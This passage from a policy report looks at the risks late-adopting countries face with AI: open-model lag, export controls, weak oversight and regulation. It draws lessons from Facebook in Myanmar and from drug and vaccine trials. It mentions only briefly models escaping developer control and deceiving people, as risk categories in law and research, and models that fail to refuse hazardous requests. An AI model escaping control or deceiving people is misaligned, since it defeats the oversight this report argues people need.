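| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different test questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions or on similar ones, which would make their models look better than they are.

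Even ten months is short compared with the adoption lag of a little over three years. A country that starts in 2028 with open-weight models will have far more capable systems than early adopters had in 2024 or 2025. But these estimates all measure only ability. GLM-5.2 was only months behind in ability and still refused none of SaferAI's hazardous tasks, so a country can't assume that safeguards will follow with the same delay.

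Future supply is uncertain too. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020.

### The World Bank's case for small AI

The World Bank argues that developing countries don't need to compete to build the most advanced AI. Five American companies plan to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than most developing countries produce in a year. Poorer countries can instead adapt existing tools to local needs at far lower cost. Many of them are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, so even a simple tool can help if it works on the phones people already own.

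Its examples include Nuru, a phone app that works offline and diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural extension officers did. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori teaches by text message. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 each.

"Small AI" covers several kinds of system with different risks. Nuru does one job, so its makers can test it on the local crops, and nobody can use it to get instructions for making a poison. A small language model that answers questions on any subject can fail in many more ways. The three small models that refused only 43.9% of harmful requests in low-resource languages were general-purpose models like this. The World Bank also counts as small AI a large cloud model that people reach by text or voice call from a basic phone. That service can have the same safeguards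 as the developer's best product, as long as whoever builds it chooses a good model and keeps the filters on.

The safety case is therefore strongest for narrow tools, but many of the things people want from AI don't fit into one. A mother with a sick child may not know whether she needs the app for coughs or the one for fevers, and a general chatbot is easier to ask.

### When a government cuts off access

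On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic suspended access for everyone to make sure it complied.

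*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards, and access began to return on July 1. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came, so few organisations can have depended on it.

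Americans lost access along with everyone else, but next time they may keep it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that could do this reliably could cut off only foreigners. A German hospital and a Ghanaian one would then both lose their models, because the risk comes from depending on a foreign supplier, whether a country adopts early or late.

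China may also restrict its exports. On October 16, 2026, it published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could still export technologies on a second, restricted list if they followed the rules. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through a developer's programming interface.

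The American order cut off models that ran on Anthropic's servers, but a similar order could not switch off an open-weight model already running in Accra. The Chinese draft would not affect online access but could make it harder for a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a foreign ministry's data centre. The draft has not stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights almost three weeks later.

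The World Bank advises countries to make sure their systems can work with several suppliers. A clinic network could use a hosted model and keep an open-weight one ready as a backup. It would have to test both in the local language, because a sudden switch to an unfamiliar model could expose patients to faults nobody had looked for.

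## How much does weaker oversight add to the risk?

A 67-year-old widow lost her subsidised grain because a government's AI system had confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later uncovered thousands of similar errors, according to the World Bank. Software that matches names will make such mistakes in any country. Oversight mostly affects how long they continue:

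total harm = harm per day × days until someone corrects the fault

In an invented example, a faulty system cuts off food for ten families a day. If officials fix it after a month, 300 families lose their food, compared with 7,300 if they take two years. Weak oversight multiplies the harm by about 24, although the software is the same.

### Five steps from harm to remedy

Getting from a harm to a remedy takes five steps, and each can fail in its own way:

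1. **Notice the harm.** The widow knew she had no grain, but it took reporters to find the pattern. Where nobody collects complaints, each victim may put the problem down to bad luck.
2. **Trace it to a system.** Of 121 economies in a World Bank database, only 43 require organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision. Elsewhere, a rejected borrower may blame the loan officer.
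3. **Compel disclosure.** Vendors often don't have to open their code or data to outsiders. Without those records, an investigator can't tell whether a fault affected one family or ten thousand.
4. **Order a correction.** If no authority can do this, the supplier fixes the fault when it suits the supplier.
5. **Compensate the victims.** Otherwise they bear the loss, and the supplier has less reason to prevent the next one.

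Small weaknesses compound because each step depends on the one before. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, victims get a full remedy in 59% of cases. If each works 60% of the time, that falls to 8%. Real steps aren't independent, since a good newspaper helps with several of them, but the drop in full remedies would still be steep.

Oversight also fails in rich countries. In the Netherlands, an automated system contributed to false accusations of child-benefit fraud against 26,000 parents. The scandal brought down the government in 2021, and the state promised victims at least €30,000 each. Dutch oversight did not prevent the harm and took years to work, but it eventually completed all five steps.

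### AI laws in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the developers' duties. The table compares these states with the European Union and with three countries well behind the leaders in using AI.

| Place | Status | Main duties or protections |
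|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
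| European Union (AI Act) | Partly in force; duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Developers of the most powerful models assess risks and report serious incidents |
| Kenya | No AI law; a Senate committee wants to shelve the bill | Data protection law covers some automated decisions |
| India | No AI law; a consultation paper is late | Sector guidelines |
| Brazil | The Senate has passed a bill; the Chamber of Deputies still had it in November | Data protection law and election rules |

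Kenya came closest to creating a dedicated regulator. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a bill for an AI commissioner who could register systems, audit them and investigate complaints. Fines would have reached 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences carried up to two years in prison. The Senate committee feared the bill would drive out local startups, which have thin margins and no compliance staff. It wants a national policy in place before legislation (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

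India has been writing guidelines instead. In November its computer emergency team, CERT-In, published rules for security audits of AI systems. The rules do not exempt small firms that run high-risk systems, but they specify no legal basis, start date or penalty (Hindustan Times, *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*, 2026). The telecom regulator has also issued draft guidelines (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). On October 8 a minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by December 6, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

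Brazil's AI bill has 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In June the president of the Chamber postponed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The vote was then delayed until after the October elections. In the meantime, Brazil's electoral court set strict requirements for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

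The difference between California and Kenya is smaller than it looks in the table, because the California law would not have helped the widow either. Its critical incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot giving one patient the wrong dose doesn't qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader and includes a single death.

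Older laws matter more for everyday harm, and some late adopters use theirs well. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a company that scanned people's irises for digital identification. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the ban only after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok under a 2012 cybercrime law because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government restored access five days later, after xAI added safeguards.

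### Rules that exist only on paper

Those regulators had staff who could act. The World Bank warns that many countries copy good laws without the means to enforce them. When it asked data protection authorities whether their budgets were adequate, 43% of those in low-income countries strongly disagreed, compared with 15% in high-income countries. These are regulators' opinions of their own budgets, and nearly all regulators would accept more money, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two groups.

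*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) gives examples from Bangladesh, Rwanda and Ghana. Chowdhury and Das, who both worked in Bangladesh's civil service, expect the country's proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most with no background in machine learning. Bangladesh's AI policy calls for seven regulatory bodies. Rwanda's AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, of which the government had raised $1.2 million by 2023. Ghana and Rwanda had each promised a Responsible AI Office, but neither office had opened by April 2026.

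Kenya's AI strategy needs about 152 billion shillings ($1.2 billion) over five years, but the government's 2026/27 spending plan has no budget line for it, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026). Several institutions are also writing their own AI rules, so someone harmed by AI may not know which one to contact.

An unenforced rule can be worse than no rule if people rely on it. For example, a hospital might buy a chatbot because the law requires an impact assessment, without knowing that nobody has read the assessment.

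Europe has trouble enforcing its rules too. Chowdhury and Das note that only eight of the 27 EU countries had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. Italy fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but the World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and Clearview still has the data. Adopting AI early does not give a country power over a company with no office there. When the World Bank assessed 53 economies, even the high-income group fell short of the minimum needed to enforce data protection properly.

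### What safety institutes overlook

AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could find faults before people get hurt. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and Brazil are missing, but so is the United Arab Emirates, where a larger share of people use AI than anywhere else. An opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warns that without its own institute, India will inherit other countries' definitions of safety.

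Kenya's membership has not satisfied Liz Orembo, a Research ICT Africa researcher who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to build a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use it. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit score that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that allows no appeal.

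She argues that safety institutes concentrate on the first kind, and that the usual remedies depend on working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and a free press. A company that publishes a bad test result may face a lawsuit or lose customers in a country with all of these, but may face no consequences elsewhere. The same model can therefore pass every safety test at home and still do harm abroad.

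The eye-screening system in Thailand and the AI assistant in Nairobi both support Orembo's point about local conditions. But her two categories overlap. She counts translation failures as deployment risks, citing a UN scientific panel's finding that machines had translated antibiotics as insecticides. That error is a defect in the model, which an institute in London could detect if it hired the right translators. The institutes have begun to do this kind of testing, trying two models in Swahili in their joint exercise. Orembo also writes that foreign systems can "often" be safe at home and unsafe abroad, but nobody has measured how often. Several models did badly on the requests written in Nigeria, even in English.

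She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. Few of Africa's 54 countries could staff their own, so they would pool experts. The institute would also work with local groups, which often hear about harms first. It could start cheaply, because anyone can test a public model without early access to unreleased ones, and hiring native speakers to check the answers costs little.

A testing institute can't order a company to fix anything, though. Its findings would protect people only if regulators or buyers acted on them. Buyers may be the better hope, because they don't need a new law to act. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a chatbot until it passes the institute's Hausa test.

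Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in the Brookings Institution article *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety can help countries that are already behind to innovate, rather than slow them down. They say that people take up a technology when they trust it, and that investors prefer predictable rules. They point to M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured customers. They also cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government, which they say cost 2.4% of a year's national income.

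Some of their evidence is weak. They put the cost of cybercrime to Africa at 10% of GDP, "or $4.12 billion", but Africa's GDP is well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of it. M-PESA also fits their argument imperfectly. It launched in 2007 with the central bank's consent, four years before Kenya passed a law on payment systems, so it is better evidence for competent supervision than for early legislation.

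### Can strict countries protect everyone else?

Weak oversight in one country may add little risk, because its citizens also benefit from strong regulators elsewhere. Training an advanced model is so expensive that developers sell the same one nearly everywhere. If European law makes a developer fix a dangerous behaviour, the fix will probably reach Kenya too. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect, a term that also covers governments copying EU law.

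Some protections travel better than others:

| Protection | Does it reach a late adopter? |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Mostly, although it works less well in some languages |
| Filters | Usually, on the developer's own service; the developer can vary them by country, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out |
| Published test results | Yes, if someone there reads them |
| Incident reports | Partly; foreign officials may learn of a global fault, but not of a death in a clinic that nobody investigated |
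| A right to complain | No |
| Compensation | Rarely, because victims usually have to sue abroad or enforce a judgment there |

Countries without a relevant law can miss out on safeguards that a company applies elsewhere. In January 2026 X, the social network that carries Grok, announced limits on editing images of real people. Some applied to all users, but X blocked the making of images of real people in underwear only in places where it was illegal. Similarly, medicines have stayed on sale in some countries after others withdrew them.

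Late adopters can copy other countries' laws, just as they adopt models that others have improved. India's technology secretary told a broadcaster that the country was studying American and European rules, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) urges India to borrow the EU's system of risk levels and avoid Europe's mistakes.

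Governments don't yet have much of a record of AI regulation to learn from. Six economies outside the EU, including Japan, South Korea and Viet Nam, have passed broad AI laws, all since the start of 2025. The EU's own duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, won't begin until December 2027, so a government that copies them now is copying untested rules. The World Bank thinks it is too early to recommend such laws to every developing country, and suggests starting with the laws a country already has.

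Early adopters may also require little of developers. The United States has no general federal AI law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, because officials have also used export controls and requests to limit releases. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Regulators in countries that adopt later, such as Kenya, can't learn from the tests while their terms and results are secret.

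Americans nonetheless have protections that Kenyans can't easily use. A patient in Ohio can sue a hospital or an AI company in an American court, and a lawyer may take the case for a share of the winnings. Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026) describes an Indian industry body's guidance on how companies should divide liability for AI. The guidance may help companies write contracts, but it doesn't give injured patients a new right to claim compensation.

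### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar adopted Facebook late and very quickly. A SIM card cost more than $200 in 2013. After foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014, the price fell to about $1.50, and by 2018 about 18 million people were using Facebook. The company already had ten years of experience in 2014, with worldwide rules against hate speech and people to enforce them. These did not protect Myanmar well, which shows that late adopters don't automatically inherit safety from earlier ones.

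Facebook's rules applied in Myanmar, but hardly anyone enforced them there. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook, and two people died in riots in Mandalay. Wired reported in 2018 that the president's office had struggled to reach anyone at the company and temporarily blocked the site. In early 2015, only two people at Facebook who could read Burmese were reviewing reported posts, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). By mid-2018 there were about 60, or roughly three per million users.

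Germany had about 1,200 reviewers at the time for some 30 million users, though some of the reviewers handled posts in other languages. A German law that took full effect in January 2018 threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million for leaving up illegal posts. Myanmar had no such law, but it was also a far less valuable market, so the law can't explain the whole difference.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A year later, the UN's fact-finding mission reported that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective". It did not determine how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent investigation. It also regretted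 that Facebook could not provide the figures on hate speech in Myanmar needed to judge the company's efforts.

Facebook then commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on corporate responsibility. When Facebook published the review in November 2018, it agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. By then it had hired more Burmese speakers and improved its detection tools. In late 2017, Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, and users reported the rest. A year later, it found 63%. These figures leave out posts that nobody caught, but they suggest that much of the problem had been a lack of effort.

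Oversight failed in Myanmar mainly because nobody could force Facebook to release records or act on the hate speech that activists had been warning it about since 2013. The Gambia, which brought a genocide case against Myanmar, had to ask an American court for posts that Facebook had deleted. One judge granted the request in September 2021, and another overturned most of the order that December. Rohingya refugees sued Facebook in California for $150 billion the same year.

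A stronger regulator in Myanmar might not have helped, because the army was spreading much of the hate. Governments can also misuse the power to order corrections, for example by making a chatbot deny a massacre. So courts and journalists independent of the government matter as much as the regulator's budget.

Courts in late-adopting countries may now be able to do more. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta over Facebook posts that allegedly fuelled killings in Ethiopia. If the claimants win, a company that serves an African country from California could have to pay for harm in that country.

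### How a chatbot differs from a social network

A post spreads from person to person, and Facebook's software can push it to millions. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a bad answer doesn't spread by itself, although the model may give the same bad answer to thousands of people separately.

Chatbots are harder for outsiders to monitor than social media. Activists in Myanmar could collect hateful posts because the posts were public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a local group wouldn't see if a model gave farmers the wrong pesticide dose in Burmese. The group could only ask the model test questions or wait for victims to come forward. The developer could search its records, but it would find the problem only if it looked and could read Burmese.

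AI developers have more control over the harm than Facebook did, because they can train a model not to write hateful posts, while Facebook had to find them among posts that other people wrote. A capable model can also review text in many languages, which could ease the shortage of Burmese speakers. But small open-weight models often fail to refuse harmful requests in languages such as Burmese.

In August 2018 Facebook removed the accounts of Myanmar's army chief and 19 other people and organisations, which it could do because they were using its service. If the army had been running an open-weight model on its own computers, no company could have switched the model off.

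## What do medicines show about importing products tested on other people?

For generations, most countries have imported medicines tested mainly on people elsewhere. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine had been on sale in Europe for about 40 years when researchers in Taiwan linked a gene variant to a reaction that made some patients' skin blister and peel off. The variant is rare in Europe, so European experience had given Taiwanese doctors little warning.

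Waiting sometimes protects a country from a harmful drug. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and American regulators had still not approved it when doctors discovered that it was harming unborn babies.

### How a medicine gets from trials to patients

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. In phase 1 it gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2 it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients and looks for signs that it works. In phase 3 it randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. A regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and the regulator can add a warning, restrict the drug or ban it.

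Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If n people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%:

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ 0.05

A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug without a reaction rules out reaction rates above about 1 in 1,000, but only for people like the participants. If a reaction affects 1 in 400 people in one country and almost nobody in another, a trial in the second country will probably miss it.

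### Who takes part in trials

The US Food and Drug Administration's *2015-2019 Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report* (2020) covers 292,766 participants in trials that supported the agency's drug approvals. About 35% were in the United States, and South Africa was the only African country with at least 1% of the total. Outside the United States, only 2% of participants were Black.

Trials of the 46 drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had about 26,000 participants. According to figures in the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, Black people made up less than 5% of participants for 32 of the 45 drugs with data on race, and for nine of those 32 the share rounded to zero. The main exception was a gonorrhoea drug, for which 55% of participants were Black.

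Asian patients have become much better represented, at least in cancer research. Hirano, Hanada and Maeda (2026), in *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials*, found that Asian patients' share of participants in trials behind American approvals rose from 9.3% in 2013–2016 to 21.4% in 2021–2024. The share of participants enrolled in Asia rose from 7.4% to 19.7%. The share of Black participants never exceeded 3.3%. Nearly half of the eligible approvals lacked usable data, so these figures are uncertain.

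Africa has a quarter of the world's disease burden but hosted only 1.1% of clinical trials in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Improving access to innovative medicines in Africa starts with clinical trials* (2025).

These gaps matter because people's bodies handle drugs differently. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2025) gives the example of a gene variant that interacts with at least 22 drugs. About 76.5% of people with African ancestry carry it, compared with 2.8% of people with European ancestry. People with two copies break down some drugs more slowly, so a standard dose may not work as expected.

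Race is only a rough guide to such differences. The variant behind the carbamazepine reaction is common in Thailand and very rare in Japan, although a trial report would count both Thai and Japanese patients as Asian.

### Carbamazepine in Taiwan

The skin reactions are called Stevens-Johnson syndrome and, in the more severe form, toxic epidermal necrolysis. The first kills up to 5% of patients and the second up to 30%, according to *Real-World Efficiency of Pharmacogenetic Screening for Carbamazepine-Induced Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions*.

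Cells display protein fragments on their surface so that the immune system can recognise infected cells. The gene HLA-B contains the instructions for one of the molecules that hold these fragments. In people with the variant HLA-B\*15:02, carbamazepine can attach to that molecule, and immune cells then attack the skin as if it were infected.

Researchers in Taiwan reported the link in 2004 after comparing the genes of patients who had reacted with those of patients who had not. Others soon confirmed it elsewhere in Asia. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*, a British guideline, describes a Thai study in which 32 of 34 patients with the reaction carried the variant, compared with 7 of 40 patients without the reaction.

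Taiwan then tested whether screening would help. Doctors at 23 hospitals screened almost 5,000 people before treatment and advised the 7.7% who carried the variant to take another drug. At the old rate of 0.23%, they would have expected about eight severe reactions, according to *HLA Associations and Clinical Implications in T-Cell Mediated Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions*, but there were none. The chance of seeing none at the old rate would have been about 1 in 3,000.

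Most carriers who switch drugs because of screening would not have had a reaction. If nearly all the reactions occur in carriers, about 33 carriers (7.7 ÷ 0.23) must switch to prevent one. That is a reasonable trade-off when other epilepsy drugs are available. Hong Kong's public hospitals began routine screening in 2008, and Taiwan's national insurance has paid for the test since 2010.

A clinic in Viet Nam that starts prescribing carbamazepine today can use what Taiwan learned, if it can afford the test, but it would have learned much less from Germany. Latecomers gain most from early adopters whose people resemble their own, so Niger may learn more about a chatbot's faults in Hausa from Nigeria than from California.

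### A malaria drug and a missing enzyme

Chlorproguanil-dapsone was a cheap malaria treatment developed for Africa. British regulators approved it for non-pregnant adults in July 2003, according to *Glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency, chlorproguanil-dapsone with artesunate and post-treatment haemolysis in African children*. The body converts dapsone into a substance that damages red blood cells. The enzyme G6PD normally helps protect these cells, but about 400 million people have too little of it. Dapsone can burst their red blood cells and leave them severely anaemic.

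G6PD deficiency is especially common where malaria is common, because it gives some protection against the disease. The drug was therefore most likely to harm people in the places it was meant for.

Researchers had tested the drug on African children, so testing on foreigners does not explain this failure. In an early phase 3 trial, the drug cured 96% of the children by day 14. But children with G6PD deficiency who took it were more likely to lose at least 2 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood within three days, a large drop for a small child who is already ill. *Randomized Trial of Safety and Effectiveness of Chlorproguanil-Dapsone and Lumefantrine-Artemether* describes plans for several studies of whether the benefits outweighed this risk in clinics that could not test for the deficiency. Researchers completed only one, in The Gambia in 2004.

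The decisive evidence came from trials of a new version that added a third ingredient, artesunate. Fanello, Karema and colleagues (2008), in *High Risk of Severe Anaemia after Chlorproguanil-Dapsone+Artesunate Antimalarial Treatment*, reanalysed a trial of 702 children and found a high risk of severe anaemia after treatment with the new version. Another trial, *Chlorproguanil−Dapsone−Artesunate versus Artemether−Lumefantrine*, enrolled 1,372 patients in five African countries. About one in ten of those with genetic results had a deficient genotype. The new version also cured a slightly smaller share of patients than an existing treatment (94.1% against 97.4%). The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, abandoned the new version and withdrew the old one in 2008.

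A British hospital could have tested a returning traveller for G6PD deficiency before prescribing the drug, but most village clinics could not. This was a context gap, as in the Thai clinics whose photographs were too dark for Google's eye-screening system. The trial had given an early warning, but nobody followed it up properly for several years.

### A vaccine that works less well where children need it most

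Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, killed about 527,000 children a year in the mid-2000s, more than 230,000 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Two new oral vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, had worked very well in trials, mainly in Latin America, Europe and the United States. But advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) suspected that the vaccines would protect the poorest children less well. Oral polio vaccine had shown the same weakness since the 1950s, as *Interventions to improve oral vaccine performance* notes. In 2005 the advisers asked for trials in Africa and Asia before they would recommend the vaccines there.

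Madhi, Cunliffe and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Human Rotavirus Vaccine on Severe Diarrhea in African Infants*, randomly gave 4,939 infants Rotarix or a placebo. They measured efficacy, the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate among vaccinated infants ÷ rate among unvaccinated infants)

| Severe rotavirus diarrhoea | South Africa | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Infants affected, placebo | 3.3% | 7.9% |
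| Infants affected, vaccine | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Efficacy | 76.9% | 49.4% |
| Cases prevented per 100 infants a year | 4.2 | 6.7 |

The rotavirus vaccine was less effective in Malawi but prevented more illness there, because rotavirus was much more common. Rejecting it in Malawi because it didn't match its European results would have been a bad mistake. Its protection also faded, and *Overview of the Development, Impacts, and Challenges of Live-Attenuated Oral Rotavirus Vaccines* gives an efficacy of only 17.6% in Malawi in the second year.

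The vaccines contain a weakened live virus that has to multiply in the baby's gut. Woodyear, Binti and Caddy (2026), in *Why does rotavirus vaccine effectiveness vary around the globe?*, review several things that can stop it. Mothers who have often had rotavirus pass on more antibodies, which can destroy the vaccine virus. Chronic malnutrition and poor sanitation can damage the gut, and oral polio vaccine given at the same time can interfere. Genes also play a part, but there is no clear evidence that the relevant variant is more common in poorer populations. None of these causes explains the whole gap, and some obvious remedies, such as withholding breast milk around the time of vaccination, have failed to improve babies' immune response.

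Poverty accounts for much of this gap. *Global estimates of rotavirus vaccine efficacy and effectiveness* (Prunas, Asare and colleagues, 2025) reports efficacy in trials ranging from 17.6% in Mali to 100% in Japan, although both estimates were very uncertain. A model using only income per head predicted how well the vaccines worked about as accurately as one that also included sanitation, child mortality and other factors. Malawi would have had a similar problem even if it had been the first country to use the vaccine.

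The vaccines have still done a lot of good. In seven African countries that introduced them in 2014 and 2015, the average share of tests that were positive for rotavirus fell from 40.5% to 16.6% (Carter, Steele and colleagues, 2026, *Rotavirus Vaccines at 20 Years*).

Scientists hoped that an injected rotavirus vaccine would work better than oral ones because it bypasses the gut. In early trials it produced plenty of antibodies in the blood. But in a trial in Ghana, Malawi and Zambia, infants who received the injection got severe rotavirus diarrhoea about 78% more often than infants given the oral vaccine Rotarix. Despite the plausible reasoning and good early results, the vaccine still needed a trial in the places where it would be used.

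Waiting for local evidence also leads to preventable deaths. The African trial began in October 2005, and WHO recommended rotavirus vaccines for all countries in 2009. If vaccination had reached half of the infants in sub-Saharan Africa and halved rotavirus deaths among them, it would have saved about 57,500 lives a year (230,000 × 0.5 × 0.5). Few governments could have bought and delivered the vaccine that quickly, so the delay probably caused far fewer deaths than this.

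### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a safe sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom were born with severely shortened arms or legs. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

The American company Richardson-Merrell had asked the FDA to approve thalidomide in September 1960. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, judged the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back, which restarted the 60 days each time. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company was still waiting for approval when the news arrived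 from Germany.

Even in the United States, Richardson-Merrell had given doctors millions of thalidomide tablets for what it called trials, and at least 17 babies were born with injuries from the drug.

The late start protected Americans only because Kelsey used the time to ask for evidence. With a less careful reviewer, the delay could have been two months. Canada also started late, in April 1961, but its government approved thalidomide. Canadian pharmacies could sell it until March 1962, more than three months after West German pharmacies had stopped.

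### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

The Philippines had the opposite experience. In April 2016 it became the first country to start a large public programme with Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine from the French company Sanofi. More than 800,000 children received at least one dose. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination, and the government suspended the programme within days.

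Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is often worse than the first. Antibodies from the first infection can attach to the new virus without destroying it and help it enter cells. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine probably acts like a first infection, so the child's first real infection can be as severe as a second one.

Sanofi's later analysis of its trials gave these five-year rates of hospital admission for dengue in children aged 9 to 16:

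| Before vaccination | Not vaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Had already had dengue | 1.88% | 0.38% |
| Had never had dengue | 1.09% | 1.57% |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance, but Sanofi found a larger and clearer increase when it included children as young as two.

In a district where 85% of children have had dengue, vaccinating 1,000 children would prevent about 13 hospital admissions and cause about one. The Philippine programme may therefore have prevented more severe illness than it caused. But it exposed children who had never had dengue to a risk their parents did not know about, and the government could not identify those children without a blood test.

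Local testing had not prevented this. One of Sanofi's two main trials included Filipino children, but the company had taken blood before vaccination from only a minority of participants, so it could not tell how the vaccine affected most of those who had never had dengue. A health ministry testing a chatbot could make a similar mistake by recording only an average score, which might be good even if the chatbot gave dangerous advice to people who write in a rural dialect.

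In 2015 Sanofi's data showed more hospital admissions among the youngest vaccinated children, so regulators limited the vaccine to those aged nine and over. Some scientists warned in 2016 that the risk might depend on previous infection rather than age.

The affair also damaged trust in other vaccines. In surveys, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. A measles epidemic killed hundreds of people in 2019, although vaccination rates had begun falling before the scandal.

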